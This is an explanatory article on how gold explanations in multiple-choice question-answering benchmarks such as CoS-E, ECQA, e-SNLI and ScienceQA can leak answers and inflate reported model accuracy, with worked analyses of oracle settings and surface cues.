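# Do question-answering models use the explanations they are given? Gold explanations and inflated benchmark scores

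## What it means to give a model the explanation

Multiple-choice question answering is a standard test for language models. The model picks an answer to each question from a short list of options, and its accuracy is the share of questions it gets right. In some experiments, the model also receives a short text explaining why the correct option is correct, and accuracy can then rise by 25 percentage points or more. This increase alone does not show that the model followed the reasons in the text.

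CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge that Alon Talmor and colleagues published in 2019, includes the question "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?" The correct answer is "have fun", and the other options are "tasty" and "indigestion". In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) collected the explanation "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." This adds that such a meal is usually a pleasant occasion, which the question doesn't state.

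By contrast, "People eating a hamburger with friends are trying to have fun" is true and fluent, but it tells the reader only which option is right. Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) wrote sentences like it on purpose in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, by turning each question into a statement and replacing the question word with the correct option. Such a text is an empty restatement, usually called "vacuous" in the literature. Real annotators write them too. One annotator, asked to explain why "people" is what you wait alongside in a reception area, wrote "People waiting alongside with when you're in a reception area".

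Both hamburger sentences count as explanations in the loose sense that researchers use. In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) define an explanation as a person's written answer to the question "Why does data point x have label y?" Many papers call this a "rationale". A gold explanation is one that comes with the dataset and that experimenters treat as correct.

### Where gold explanations come from

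Rajani and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to explain why the correct answer to each question was the most appropriate one. Each worker saw the question, the options and the correct answer, highlighted the words in the question that justified the answer, and then wrote a brief explanation building on them. The software rejected explanations that had fewer than four words or merely copied the question or an option. One worker explained each question. The resulting dataset, CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations), has a version with three options per question and a later, harder version with five.

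The procedure followed that of *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), which collected explanations for natural language inference. In that task the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. As with CoS-E, the workers knew the correct label before they wrote. The rules were stricter, because an explanation had to make sense to someone who had not read the two sentences. Camburu and colleagues preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women".

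So the annotator is usually justifying an answer that someone else chose. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, reviewed 65 explanation datasets and noted that this practice assumes the annotator agrees with the answer. If the annotator is unsure, the explanation may be "at best a hypothesis and at worst a guess". They would prefer that the same person supply both the answer and the explanation. A more immediate worry for anyone who gives these explanations to a model is that the writer knew the answer, so the text can reveal it whether or not the reasons are good.

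Models now write such explanations too, often under the same conditions. *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.4 Korean exam questions with the options and correct answers, and had it write step-by-step solutions that also explain why the other options are wrong. The paper calls these solutions "silver reasoning" because no subject expert had checked them. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) compares explanations by people, by the model under test and by a separate model, all written with the correct label in view. When the model under test had first answered wrongly, it wrote a new explanation for the correct answer. "Generated explanation" is therefore an incomplete description unless it also says whether the model saw the correct answer.

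The workers' two steps produce two kinds of explanation. Highlights are words selected from the input, while free text can say anything, including facts that don't appear in the question. For the hamburger question, an annotator might highlight "hamburger" and "friends", which shows where to look but leaves out the step from eating with friends to having fun. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, use this question to argue that highlights are inadequate for tasks that need outside knowledge. Free text can supply the missing step, but because it can say anything, it can also state the answer. The most important experiments here use free text.

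### Four ways to arrange the input

Wiegreffe and colleagues write I for the input (the question with its options), R for the rationale and O for the output. This shorthand covers the setups that recur throughout this literature.

| Arrangement | What the answering model receives | Explanation in training? | Explanation in testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question to answer (I→O) | Question and options | No | No |
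| Question plus explanation to answer (IR→O) | Question, options and explanation | Yes, for some or all questions | Yes in the oracle setting; no in the training-only version |
| Explanation alone to answer (R→O) | Explanation and options | Yes | Yes |
| Question to explanation to answer (I→R→O) | A generated explanation and the options, sometimes with the question | Yes; a first model learns to write explanations from gold ones | Generated explanation only |

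A model trained and tested on the question and options alone gives the baseline accuracy, against which experimenters measure any gain.

For each answer option, Rajani and colleagues joined the question, the explanation and that option into one sequence, which BERT, a language model from 2018, processed for a small classifier on top. They ran two versions that are easy to confuse. In the training-only version, the model is trained on questions with explanations and tested on questions without them, so any gain must come from something it retained. In the other version, the explanation is also present at test time. Rajani and colleagues call this "an unfair setting", because the person who wrote the explanation had seen the answer, and they report it only as an upper bound. A test that gives the model information that would not exist in real use is called an oracle setting.

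How unfair it is to provide explanations at test time depends on the intended use. Hase and Bansal accept that doing so makes sense in an interactive system, where a person is already watching and giving feedback. If the aim is full automation, nobody is there to write the explanations, and a person who could explain the right answer could just as well have given it. The apparent improvement in the model may then be "essentially the cost of human labeling". *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) likewise notes that in a real-world setting one cannot expect to have gold explanations at inference time, when the model has to produce its answer.

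Researchers can also vary the use of explanations separately in training and in testing. Sun and colleagues trained models with explanations for 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% or all of the training questions, then tested each model both with and without explanations. This matters because a model trained without explanations may do poorly when given one in the test, whatever its content, because the format is unfamiliar.

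Much current work does no such training and puts the explanation in the prompt instead, where its position still matters. Dhaini and colleagues attach explanations to a few worked examples that come before the test question, but not to the test question itself. That is closer to the training-only version than to the oracle setting. Explaining the examples and explaining the test question both count as "prompting with explanations", but a gain from one is little evidence of a gain from the other.

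Giving a model the explanation without the question is a diagnostic test. The model's accuracy, called explanation-only accuracy, indicates how far the explanation gives the answer away by itself. In CommonsenseQA, the model still needs to see the answer options, since they change from question to question. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that this is an odd task. The annotator wrote the hamburger sentence to go with a question, but the model has to choose among "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" without seeing that question.

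The remaining arrangement needs no human at test time. One model learns from gold explanations to write its own from the question and options, and a second model uses these explanations to answer. Camburu and colleagues, and later Wiegreffe and colleagues, give the second model only the explanation (and the options, where these vary between questions). Rajani and colleagues also give it the question and train it on generated explanations, so that its training and test explanations come from the same source. Wiegreffe and colleagues train it on human explanations instead.

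### Three questions that a rise in accuracy runs together

Suppose a model scores higher with gold explanations than without them. "The explanations helped" could then be an answer to any of these questions:

1. Does accuracy rise? This compares the score with explanations to the baseline accuracy.
2. Does the answer depend on the explanation at all? It does if removing or altering the explanation, with the question left alone, changes the answer.
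3. Does the answer depend on the content of the explanation? Use of content means that the answer depends on the facts and reasons in the text, taken together with the question.

An explanation can raise a model's accuracy and change its answers even if the model uses no reasons from the text. One example is a program that ignores the question and picks the option sharing the most words with the explanation, or picks at random if there is no explanation. Given the empty restatement "People eating a hamburger with friends are trying to have fun", it correctly picks "have fun". Without the text it would be right one time in three, so the explanation raises its accuracy. Removing the text often changes the answer, so the answer depends on the explanation. But the text contains no reasons, and the program would not use them if it did. If "get indigestion" replaced "have fun" in the text, the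 program would answer "indigestion".

This is answer leakage, which means that the explanation lets a reader pick the answer without working through the question or the reasons given. The program exploits a surface feature, a property of the text that predicts the answer without being a reason for it. A repeated word is an obvious example, and sentence order can also be one.

The good explanation is the harder case. "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" contains none of the options, but "good time" is close to a synonym of "have fun", and neither of the other options has a similar meaning. A model could match the two phrases without using the question, so a correct answer doesn't show that it used the explanation's content either. To test that, one would have to change the question, for example by asking what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to avoid. The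 explanation would still be true, but the best option would be "indigestion". A model that only matches phrases would still answer "have fun", while one that combines the explanation with the question should switch.

Camburu and colleagues give a neater example from natural language inference. "A woman is a person" correctly explains why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park". It explains equally well why the same premise contradicts "There is no person in the park". The same explanation can therefore support different answers, depending on the sentence paired with the premise.

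A model can also depend on an explanation without becoming more accurate. Experimenters sometimes use a swapped explanation, one taken from a different question, as a control. Sun and colleagues quote a sound explanation for a question about a punctured basketball: "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it." If this explanation is paired with the hamburger question, the model's answer may change for the worse. A model may also use an explanation's content and gain nothing, because it already contained the relevant knowledge about eating hamburgers with friends. Hase and Bansal take this possibility seriously because large models store so much knowledge that on some tasks people may have nothing to add. An unchanged score is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use its explanations.

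Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, drew a similar distinction for a slightly different purpose. They studied simulators, people or models that try to predict another model's answer with or without that model's explanation. A simulator can succeed because the input alone makes the answer easy to guess, because the explanation restates the answer, or because the explanation's meaning is informative in the context of the input. Only the last reflects well on the explanation. They add that leaking the answer does not make an explanation bad, and Sun and colleagues agree. A person explaining why the answer is "have fun" will naturally say "fun". Leakage becomes a problem when an experimenter treats the resulting accuracy as evidence about reasoning.

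### Explanations that a model writes about itself

A gold explanation gives the reasons why an answer, such as "have fun", is correct. It doesn't describe how any particular model works. When a model explains its own answer, readers usually take the text as an account of how the model reached it, and a different standard applies. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definitions, by which an explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process.

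Suppose a model answers "indigestion" and then writes "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time". This explanation gets a perfect score for resemblance to the gold explanation, even though it supports an answer the model did not give. Hase and colleagues raised this objection to the then-common practice of grading generated explanations by their overlap with human ones. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people who could tell by reading whether an explanation matches the model's workings would not need the explanation. Correct labels do not help either, since a faithful explanation of a wrong answer has to show why the model gave it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because nobody can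 observe the model's reasoning directly and the available tests rely on different assumptions.

The order of writing matters here. With $x$ for the input, $e$ for the explanation and $\hat{y}$ for the model's answer, Sun's two basic orders are:

- predict, then explain: $\hat{y} \sim p(\hat{y} \mid x)$, then $e \sim p(e \mid x, \hat{y})$
- explain, then predict: $e \sim p(e \mid x)$, then $\hat{y} \sim p(\hat{y} \mid x, e)$

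In the first order, the answer comes before the explanation, so the explanation cannot have influenced it. In the second, the explanation can influence the answer, as can chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps that a model writes out before it answers. The model may still make little use of $e$, since $\hat{y}$ also depends directly on $x$.

Some designs close that route by giving the second model the explanation without the question. Researchers have called such systems faithful by construction, because the second model has to rely on the explanation to answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues are sceptical, partly because a model can hardly explain an answer it has not yet chosen, at least implicitly. The hamburger question also suggests that the second model can rely on the explanation without treating it as a reason. If the first model writes "they are trying to have fun", the second can simply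 pick the option with the matching words.

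## How much accuracy rises with a gold explanation

Rajani and colleagues ran their oracle experiment on the three-option version of CommonsenseQA, training BERT on 7,610 questions and validating it on 950. The input always included the answer options, and they varied the rest. Random guessing would score about 33.3%.

| Explanation supplied in training and validation | Accuracy with the question | Accuracy without the question |
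|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | not run |
| Words the annotator highlighted in the question | 70.0% | 53.0% |
| Free-text explanation | 89.8% | 84.5% |
| Free-text explanations that share no word with any option (23% of them) | 67.6% | not run |

The free-text explanation raises accuracy by 26.0 points, from about 606 correct answers to about 853. A model trained with explanations but tested without them reaches only 65.5%, so nearly all of the gain depends on having the explanation at test time.

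When BERT has the explanation, adding the question raises accuracy by only 5.3 points, or about 50 more correct answers out of 950. Without the explanation, adding the question raises accuracy by 30.5 points, from 33.3% for guessing to 63.8%. BERT is also far more accurate with the explanation but without the question than with the question but without the explanation.

Adding the question gains little partly because of a ceiling effect. Accuracy with the explanation alone is already 84.5%, and adding the question gains about a third of the remaining 15.5 points. But if most explanations were premises that a reader had to combine with the question, like "A woman is a person", explanation-only accuracy should have been much closer to chance.

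BERT may still have used the reasons in the text, because an explanation often repeats much of the question. "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" mentions both the hamburger and the friends, so deleting the question leaves much of its content in place.

The highlighted words, which cannot contain outside facts, add 6.2 points, presumably by indicating which words matter. Rajani and colleagues rightly conclude that free text supplies a lot of information that highlighting doesn't. These scores can't distinguish whether that information is knowledge about the world or simply the identity of the correct option.

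People did much worse than BERT at the explanation-only task. When Rajani and colleagues showed Mechanical Turk workers the human explanations without the questions, the workers reached the intended answer only 52% of the time. They may have been careless, but BERT had also trained on thousands of these explanations and may have learned patterns in how annotators write that a newcomer would miss.

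### What the 67.6% measures

Rajani and colleagues take the last row of the table, where the explanations cannot name an option, as evidence that explanations help "beyond just mentioning the correct or incorrect answers". The strength of that evidence depends on what they did with the other 77% of questions, which they don't report.

If those questions stayed in the validation set without explanations, accuracy rose by 3.8 points over all 950 questions, although only about 220 of them had gained an explanation. If the whole improvement came from those 220, their accuracy rose by about 16.5 points, a large effect.

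If the other questions were instead dropped, we can learn almost nothing from this row. The 67.6% would be a score on about 220 questions, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 6 points either way. Those questions may be easier or harder than average, so the 63.8% baseline would no longer be the right comparison. BERT would also have had only about 1,750 training questions.

The first reading is more likely, since the table's caption names the full validation split and Rajani and colleagues compare the figure directly with the baseline. But the filter catches only shared words, so it would keep near-synonyms such as "good time" for "have fun".

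### The annotator transmits the answer

To see how the annotator's sight of the answer affects the score, write $Q$ for the question with its options, $K$ for what the annotator knows, $A$ for the correct answer and $E$ for the explanation. Then

$$E = f(Q, K, A).$$

The experimenter hopes that $E$ passes on some of $K$, such as the fact that people eat hamburgers with friends for pleasure. But $A$ is also an input to $f$, and $E$ can reveal it in very little text. If a reader finds the options equally likely, identifying the right one takes $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits of information with five options and $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits with three. A single letter chosen freely from the alphabet can carry 4.70 bits, and a CoS-E explanation has at least four words.

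An annotator could therefore give away every answer in explanations that contain no knowledge. For example, the annotator could begin with "Usually" when the first option is correct, "People" when the second is and "Because" when the third is, and then write nonsense. A model trained on enough of these texts would learn the code and score close to 100%. No real annotator does this on purpose, but the accuracy figure would not reveal such a code.

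The same point can be put in terms of uncertainty. Let $H(A \mid Q)$ be a reader's uncertainty about the answer after seeing the question, and $H(A \mid Q, E)$ the uncertainty that remains after the explanation too. The explanation has supplied

$$I(A; E \mid Q) = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, E).$$

The last term falls to zero whether the explanation simply states the answer or gives a complete argument that the reader can follow. Both supply the same amount of information about $A$, so a model that uses all of that information gets the same score either way.

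The 89.8% thus reflects BERT, the annotator and the answer key together. BERT's accuracy without the annotator and the answer key, 63.8%, measures its own ability to answer commonsense questions.

It was still reasonable to run the test. If accuracy had stayed at 63.8% with gold explanations, building a system that writes explanations for this version of BERT to read would have been pointless. The high score shows that BERT can extract something useful from such text, and Rajani and colleagues present it as a measure of how much accuracy could improve.

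But a system that writes its own explanations has no answer key. Suppose its explanation supports the correct option with probability $p$, the reader then answers correctly with probability $r$, and the reader answers correctly with probability $s$ when the explanation supports a wrong option. Overall accuracy is

$$p\,r + (1-p)\,s.$$

Gold explanations set $p$ to about 1, so the oracle score mostly measures $r$. With $r = 0.898$, and assuming for simplicity that the reader always follows a wrong explanation ($s = 0$), accuracy falls to 57.3% if the writer picks the right option only as often as the baseline model does ($p = 0.638$). To match the baseline, the writer would have to support the right option about 71% of the time. Most of the improvement from the baseline to the oracle score therefore depends on having a writer that can already answer the questions.

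### ScienceQA

*Learn to Explain* (Lu, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) introduced ScienceQA, a set of 21,208 multiple-choice questions from elementary and high school science curricula. Most questions come with a gold lecture, which gives general background such as what a force is, and a gold explanation, which gives the specific reason for the answer. For example, one explanation is that the force of a baby's hand on a cabinet door is a pull because it is directed toward the hand. Lu and colleagues put this gold text into the test prompts of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020.

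| Gold text supplied with the test question | What GPT-3 writes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Answer | 73.97% |
| None | Answer, then its own lecture and explanation | 75.17% |
| Lecture | Answer | 73.59% |
| Explanation | Answer | 94.03% |
| Lecture and explanation | Answer | 94.13% |

Adding the gold explanation raises accuracy by about 20 points, while adding the gold lecture doesn't raise it at all. ScienceQA has only 261 different lectures for 17,798 questions, so each lecture serves 68 questions on average and can hardly reveal the answer to any particular one. An explanation can reveal the answer because it belongs to a single question.

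This fits the view that the gain comes from explanations giving away the answer, but it doesn't prove it. The lectures may not have helped because they mostly repeated information GPT-3 had already learned. Also, nearly half of the questions include an image, and GPT-3 received only a computer-written caption of it. The explanations sometimes describe the image, so they might supply a fact needed to answer the question that GPT-3 couldn't get any other way, such as which way the door moves.

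Lu and colleagues describe the 94.13% as an upper bound and suggest that generating correct explanations before answering could close the gap. When they had GPT-3 write the lecture, the explanation or both before its answer, accuracy on 1,000 test questions fell from 73.6% to between 51.5% and 60.6%. They attribute the drop mainly to outputs that stopped or ran out of space before reaching an answer, so it is weak evidence about whether the idea works.

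Better models have since passed the upper bound that *Learn to Explain* reported in 2022 for one model given gold explanations. *Mimicking or Reasoning* (2025) reports ScienceQA scores between 97.2% and 98.6% for four open models from the InternVL2.5 family without gold explanations, though the comparison is loose because these models process the images directly. Adding gold explanations to the worked examples in their prompts, but not to the test question, mostly changed their ScienceQA scores by less than one point.

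### Oracle results on models from 2026

Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write solutions to Korean exam questions with the correct answers in view. They then sampled 150 of these solutions, deleted 218 explicit statements of the final answer, and asked GPT-5.4 to answer the questions given the remaining text. It answered all 150 correctly, compared with 118 (78.7%) when it saw only the questions and options.

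GPT-5.4 both wrote and read the solutions, so $K$ is the same on both sides, and no outside expert added a fact the model lacked. The only outside information was the answer key, which was apparently enough to turn 32 wrong answers into right ones after the explicit statements were removed. Because the solutions also cover the wrong options, a reader could still find the answer by elimination.

Besides marking the correct option, the key may have led GPT-5.4 to recall a relevant rule it had not thought of. Writing out the steps might also have helped by itself, but Kim and colleagues did not test this with solutions written without the key. They conclude only that the solutions contain enough information to recover the answer, and they warn that individual steps may still be wrong.

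The same paper has a second experiment, in which the reference material cannot simply name the answer. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to build 287 new questions from sets of facts and rules. GPT-5.4 then wrote the reference material from those sets without seeing the questions. One version had three statements of fact, and a longer version added statements about how the facts apply.

| Model | No help | Facts | Facts and how they apply |
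|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.0% | 95.8% | 97.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.7% | 92.0% | 95.5% |
| Solar Open (a Korean model) | 31.7% | 68.3% | 80.5% |

The two strongest models gain 5.9 and 10.8 points in total, partly because they had little room to improve. Solar Open gains 48.8 points from text whose writer had not seen the question, nearly twice what BERT gained from CoS-E. A large rise therefore does not by itself show answer leakage. These facts fit the questions much better than anything a search would probably find, because the questions came from the same sets. This is therefore also an oracle setting, but the model must still work out which fact applies to the case.

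### How oracle scores end up in the wrong comparison

Rajani and colleagues put their oracle scores in a separate table and explained the problem beside it, but the scores are still easy to confuse. The table row "CoS-E-open-ended" reports 65.5% with explanations only in training, while the oracle score of 89.8% has the same label plus an asterisk. Anyone who copies the oracle row without its asterisk credits the method with an extra 24 points. The 89.8% also comes from three-option questions, so it isn't comparable with scores on the later five-option version, where the same paper's BERT baseline was 56.7%.

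The abstract of *Learn to Explain* reports that chain-of-thought prompting improves GPT-3 by 1.20% and, in the next sentence, that feeding explanations into the input improves it by 18.96%. Both are differences in percentage points, but only the first describes a system that could answer a question without being given its explanation. Lu and colleagues mark the second as an upper bound. A reader who remembers only that "explanations improved GPT-3 by 19%" would miss that the model was given the explanations.

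A researcher could also easily produce an oracle score by accident. In Lu and colleagues' prompt codes, `QCM→ALE` means that GPT-3 receives the question, context and options and writes the answer, lecture and explanation, while `QCMLE*→A` means that it also receives the lecture and explanation and writes only the answer. The dataset stores all of these fields together. Code that formats worked examples with their explanations and reuses the same template for the test question would put the gold text in the prompt, yet it would run normally and report a score in the nineties.

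Comparisons with systems that had no explanation are harder to spot because every number in them can be correct. On ScienceQA, GPT-3 scored 94.13% with the gold text, while human participants scored 88.40% without it. Lu and colleagues leave the oracle scores out of the table that compares models with people. A leaderboard that merged the two tables would show GPT-3 beating people by almost 6 points in 2022.

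*MedExpQA* (2024) compares scores with gold explanations written by doctors and scores with automatically retrieved medical documents, using questions from Spanish medical residency exams. On the English questions, a fine-tuned version of the open model Mistral scored 68.0% with no help, 75.2% with up to 32 retrieved documents and 94.4% with the full gold explanation. The paper concludes that retrieval methods "still have a long way to go" to approach gold knowledge.

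The 19-point gap exaggerates how badly retrieval performed, though it may well have performed badly. One question asks for the false statement, and the doctor's explanation goes through the options by number and includes "This option is false" for the third, which gives away the answer. A medical article about the same kidney disease would not refer to option 3. *MedExpQA* partly allows for this by also testing explanations with such phrases hidden, which lowers Mistral's score from 94.4% to 88.0%. The lower score is a better target for retrieval, although any remaining hints still inflate it.

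The problem also arises in *AdaptMMBench* (2026), which tests how models use visual tools. GPT-5 scores 78.69% when it decides for itself whether to use a tool and 88.69% in the oracle condition, where it receives the ideal tool output. The paper infers that poor tool use limits current models more than poor reasoning does. That follows only if the ideal output contains none of the reasoning. Some of the tasks require auxiliary lines, which are added to a geometry diagram to make a solution possible. Choosing the line is often the hardest part of the reasoning, and a model that receives the line doesn't have to do it.

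One safeguard is to check whether the extra input would exist before anyone knew the answer. *A Regime Theory of Controller Class Selection for LLM Action Decisions* (2026) applies this rule to systems that choose among several ways of responding. Its most informed class of system may use side information only if that information is available at prediction time and does not depend on the correct label. Text that software reads from an image meets these conditions, but a gold explanation does not if its writer had seen the answer.

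Another approach is to treat a benchmark with explanations as a different test from the original. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) put part of a worked solution in the prompt, after rewording it to remove the final answer. They define a hint level $H$, where $H = 0$ is the original benchmark and each higher level is a separate, easier one. Some very small models that score close to zero on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, score above 7% when the prompt includes half of the solution's words.

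van Adrichem and colleagues don't count this as an improvement in the models. They use scores at many hint levels to predict how larger models will do at $H = 0$, with no hint, and their method cuts the median forecasting error from 21 percentage points to 4.3 across several benchmarks and model families.

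## How an explanation can give the answer away

Annotators who know the answer can reveal it in several ways, usually without meaning to. Some clues are easy to spot and delete, but others remain even after every mention of the correct option is removed.

### Naming the correct option

Rajani and colleagues found that 58% of the explanations in the three-option version of CoS-E contain the correct option. One question asks what people do during their time off from work. The answer is "take trips", and the worker's explanation mentions "something relaxing, such as taking trips". To explain why a hiker put his food in a backpack, another worker wrote "Backpacks are used on hikes".

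Consider again the word-matching program that ignores the question. Here it picks the option that the explanation names, and guesses among the three if there is none. Assuming that no explanation also names a wrong option, its expected accuracy is

$$0.58 \times 1 + 0.42 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.72.$$

This is 8 points higher than the 63.8% BERT scored when given the questions without explanations. BERT scored 84.5% when given only the explanation and options, so simple word matching could account for about three quarters of its improvement over guessing.

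The 72% is an upper limit because the assumption behind it is false. Rajani and colleagues found that many explanations also name wrong options. If a quarter of the explanations that name the correct option also name one wrong option, and the program picks between the two at random, its accuracy falls to about 65%. Explanations that name only a wrong option could lower its accuracy by up to 6 more points. With that full loss, the program, which doesn't read the questions, would score about 5 points below BERT.

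Stated answers also complicate current work on reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) scores how useful part of one model's reasoning is to another model. Removing credit when that part already stated the answer moved six of the twelve models three or more places in the ranking on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

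*Reasoning that Travels* (2026) looks for the earliest point at which the reasoning reveals the answer. For competition maths problems with whole-number answers, a program searches for the number. For multiple-choice questions, where the answer may be paraphrased, a separate model judges the text. The model marks leakage only where one continuous passage explicitly states the complete answer, so it would not flag reasoning that rejected nine of ten options and then stopped.

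### Restating the question and ruling out the other options

An explanation that merely restates the question with the answer filled in gives away more than a bare mention of the correct option. Sun and colleagues quote a CoS-E explanation for the question of where a human can find clothes that aren't pants: "dress shop can a human find clothes that aren't pants." The worker replaced "where" with the correct option. Even if such a sentence mentions two options, a reader can tell which one is the answer from its position.

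These sentences do well on any measure that rewards an explanation for making the answer predictable. *RORA* (2024), which proposes a way to score explanations, points out that a bad explanation can score very highly on such a measure by restating the label.

Ruling out the other options is more common in ECQA, a second set of explanations for the five-option CommonsenseQA questions, which Shourya Aggarwal and colleagues published in 2021. Its annotators explained why the correct option is right and why the others are wrong. For the question "A cat can't talk, but a cat can what?", *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021) quotes the ECQA explanation "A cat can meow but cannot see the king." Both "meow" and "see king" are options, so the word-matching program would have to choose between them at random, but a model that has learned that "but cannot" usually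 introduces a wrong option could choose "meow".

An explanation that rejects every wrong option gives the answer away even if it never mentions the correct one. The ECQA explanation for the reception-area question includes the sentence "You cant wait along with a motel, hotel, chair or a hospital." That leaves only "people", so deleting that word from the explanation would not hide the answer.

Elimination can also be good reasoning. One question asks what all the parts are important in, given that a pawn can be versatile, and the answer is "chess game". The ECQA annotator explains that "chess set" is wrong because people use a chess set to play a game and it isn't itself a game. The same annotator gives no reason for dismissing three other options, writing "Scheme, checkers and north carolina are irrelevant answers", but this is just as useful to a model looking for the answer.

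### Sentence order

Sun and colleagues noticed that every ECQA explanation begins with the correct option, followed by the others. A model could therefore choose whichever option comes first without using the meaning of the explanation.

To test this, they trained T5, a language model Google released in 2019, on questions with ECQA explanations in their original order. They then tested it on explanations in the original order and on the same explanations with their sentences randomly shuffled. For comparison, they also trained T5 on shuffled explanations.

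| Training questions with an explanation | Trained on original order, tested on original order | Trained on original order, tested on shuffled | Trained on shuffled, tested on shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93.94% | 76.66% | 86.35% |
| 10% | 96.56% | 73.46% | 93.01% |
| 20% | 97.21% | 70.02% | 94.70% |
| 30% | 97.46% | 66.91% | 95.52% |
| 100% | 97.79% | 76.33% | 96.56% |

Shuffling the sentences, without changing any of them, lowers the first model's accuracy by 17 points. As the share of training questions with explanations rises from 5% to 30%, accuracy on the original order improves while accuracy on shuffled text falls by almost 10 points. We would expect this if T5 relied more on sentence order as it saw more ordered explanations. Accuracy on shuffled text recovers at 100%, which doesn't fit this pattern, but that row seems to come from a single training run, while the others average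 three.

Shuffled explanations are also harder to follow, since a phrase like "such places" may come before any place is named. But this can't explain most of the loss. T5 scored 86.35% on shuffled explanations after training on equally few of them, so it could still extract the answer.

Sun and colleagues recommend shuffling ECQA explanations before training on them. Shuffling removes the order cue but keeps the option names and the rejections, which is probably why the score in the last column is still 96.56%.

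A model may learn from one dataset to choose the first option an explanation mentions, then do the same with explanations from another. Sun and colleagues trained T5 on CoS-E explanations for 20% of the questions and tested it with ECQA explanations, which it had never seen in training. It scored 83.40% when the ECQA explanations were in their original order and 62.71% when they were shuffled. This interpretation is tentative because the gap shrank to less than 2 points when T5 trained on all the CoS-E explanations.

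Models that are shown the answer also tend to put it early in their explanations. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) counts reasoning as "answer-first" if the correct answer appears in the first 20% of the text. Showing the answer to the model writing the explanation raised the share of answer-first reasoning by 20.8 percentage points. The researchers also made early answers less common by changing only the instructions while keeping the answer visible, so experimenters can control this cue to some extent when they collect generated explanations.

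### Wording typical of one label

CommonsenseQA has different options for every question, so no phrase can always signal the same answer. Natural language inference has the same three labels for every example (entailment, contradiction and neutral), so a model can learn which expressions usually go with each label, much as it could learn the artificial code based on an explanation's first word.

Camburu and colleagues found such expressions in e-SNLI. Their annotators often wrote "Just because … doesn't mean …" for neutral pairs, "… implies …" for entailment and "It can either be … or …" for contradiction, filling the gaps with the two sentences. The researchers considered these uninformative and had workers rewrite every explanation that differed from a known template by fewer than about ten single-character edits, 11% of the total. This filter missed looser matches, and the finished dataset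 still includes "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother", whose wording strongly suggests the neutral label.

Camburu and colleagues then trained a network to predict the label from the explanation alone.

| What the model reads | Accuracy on the test set |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis only | 67% |
| Premise and hypothesis | 84.01% |
| Explanation only | 96.83% |

The first row comes from earlier work by Suchin Gururangan and colleagues. Random guessing would score about 33%. Replacing both sentences with the explanation raised accuracy by almost 13 points.

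Camburu and colleagues' explain-then-predict system only works if explanations indicate their labels, so they didn't regard this as a defect. They also recognised that an explanation need not indicate its label, as with "A woman is a person". An annotator could instead explain the contradiction in that example by writing that there can't be "no person in the park" if a woman is there, which reveals the label by itself. The 96.83% suggests that most annotators wrote explanations that reveal the label.

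Typical wording isn't always a sign of a poor explanation, either. Wiegreffe and Marasović argue that some explanations that follow a template are correct, and that researchers should accept the structure where it suits the task. Two contradictory statements can't both be true, so a good explanation of a contradiction will often contain "cannot". This creates a problem for experimenters, because a classifier could get the label from "cannot" without checking what the sentence says about women or parks.

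### The choice of which words to highlight

Highlights can also give the answer away, even though annotators can only select words that are already in the input, because the pattern of selected words can reveal the label. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that selecting a single feature, such as one word, is enough to encode the label if there are at least as many features as labels. For example, the selector could highlight the first word for one label and the second word for another, and a reader who knew this code could work out the label from the position of the highlight alone.

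That proof concerns models that learn to highlight. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, tested whether such models leave usable patterns in practice. They gave a second classifier only the positions of the highlights, without any words, and had it predict the first model's decision. On AG News, a set of news articles in four categories, the classifier was right 35% to 42% of the time, depending on the highlighting model, compared with 25% for guessing. They note that this doesn't prove the first model used the pattern to decide, but nothing in that model's design prevents this.

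The instructions given to human annotators can make their highlights reveal the label. In e-SNLI, annotators had to highlight at least one word in the premise for entailment and at least one in each sentence for contradiction. For neutral pairs, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a sensible reason for the last rule: annotators found neutral pairs confusing and tended to focus on details of the premise that were missing from the hypothesis, rather than the reverse.

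The rule has an unfortunate side effect, though. If the premise has no highlights, the pair must be neutral. A program could therefore identify every neutral pair from the positions alone. If the three labels are equally common and the program tosses a coin between the other two, its expected accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 66.7\%.$$

This matches the accuracy of the model that is given the whole hypothesis. The program could be even more accurate, because a hypothesis without highlights must belong to an entailment pair.

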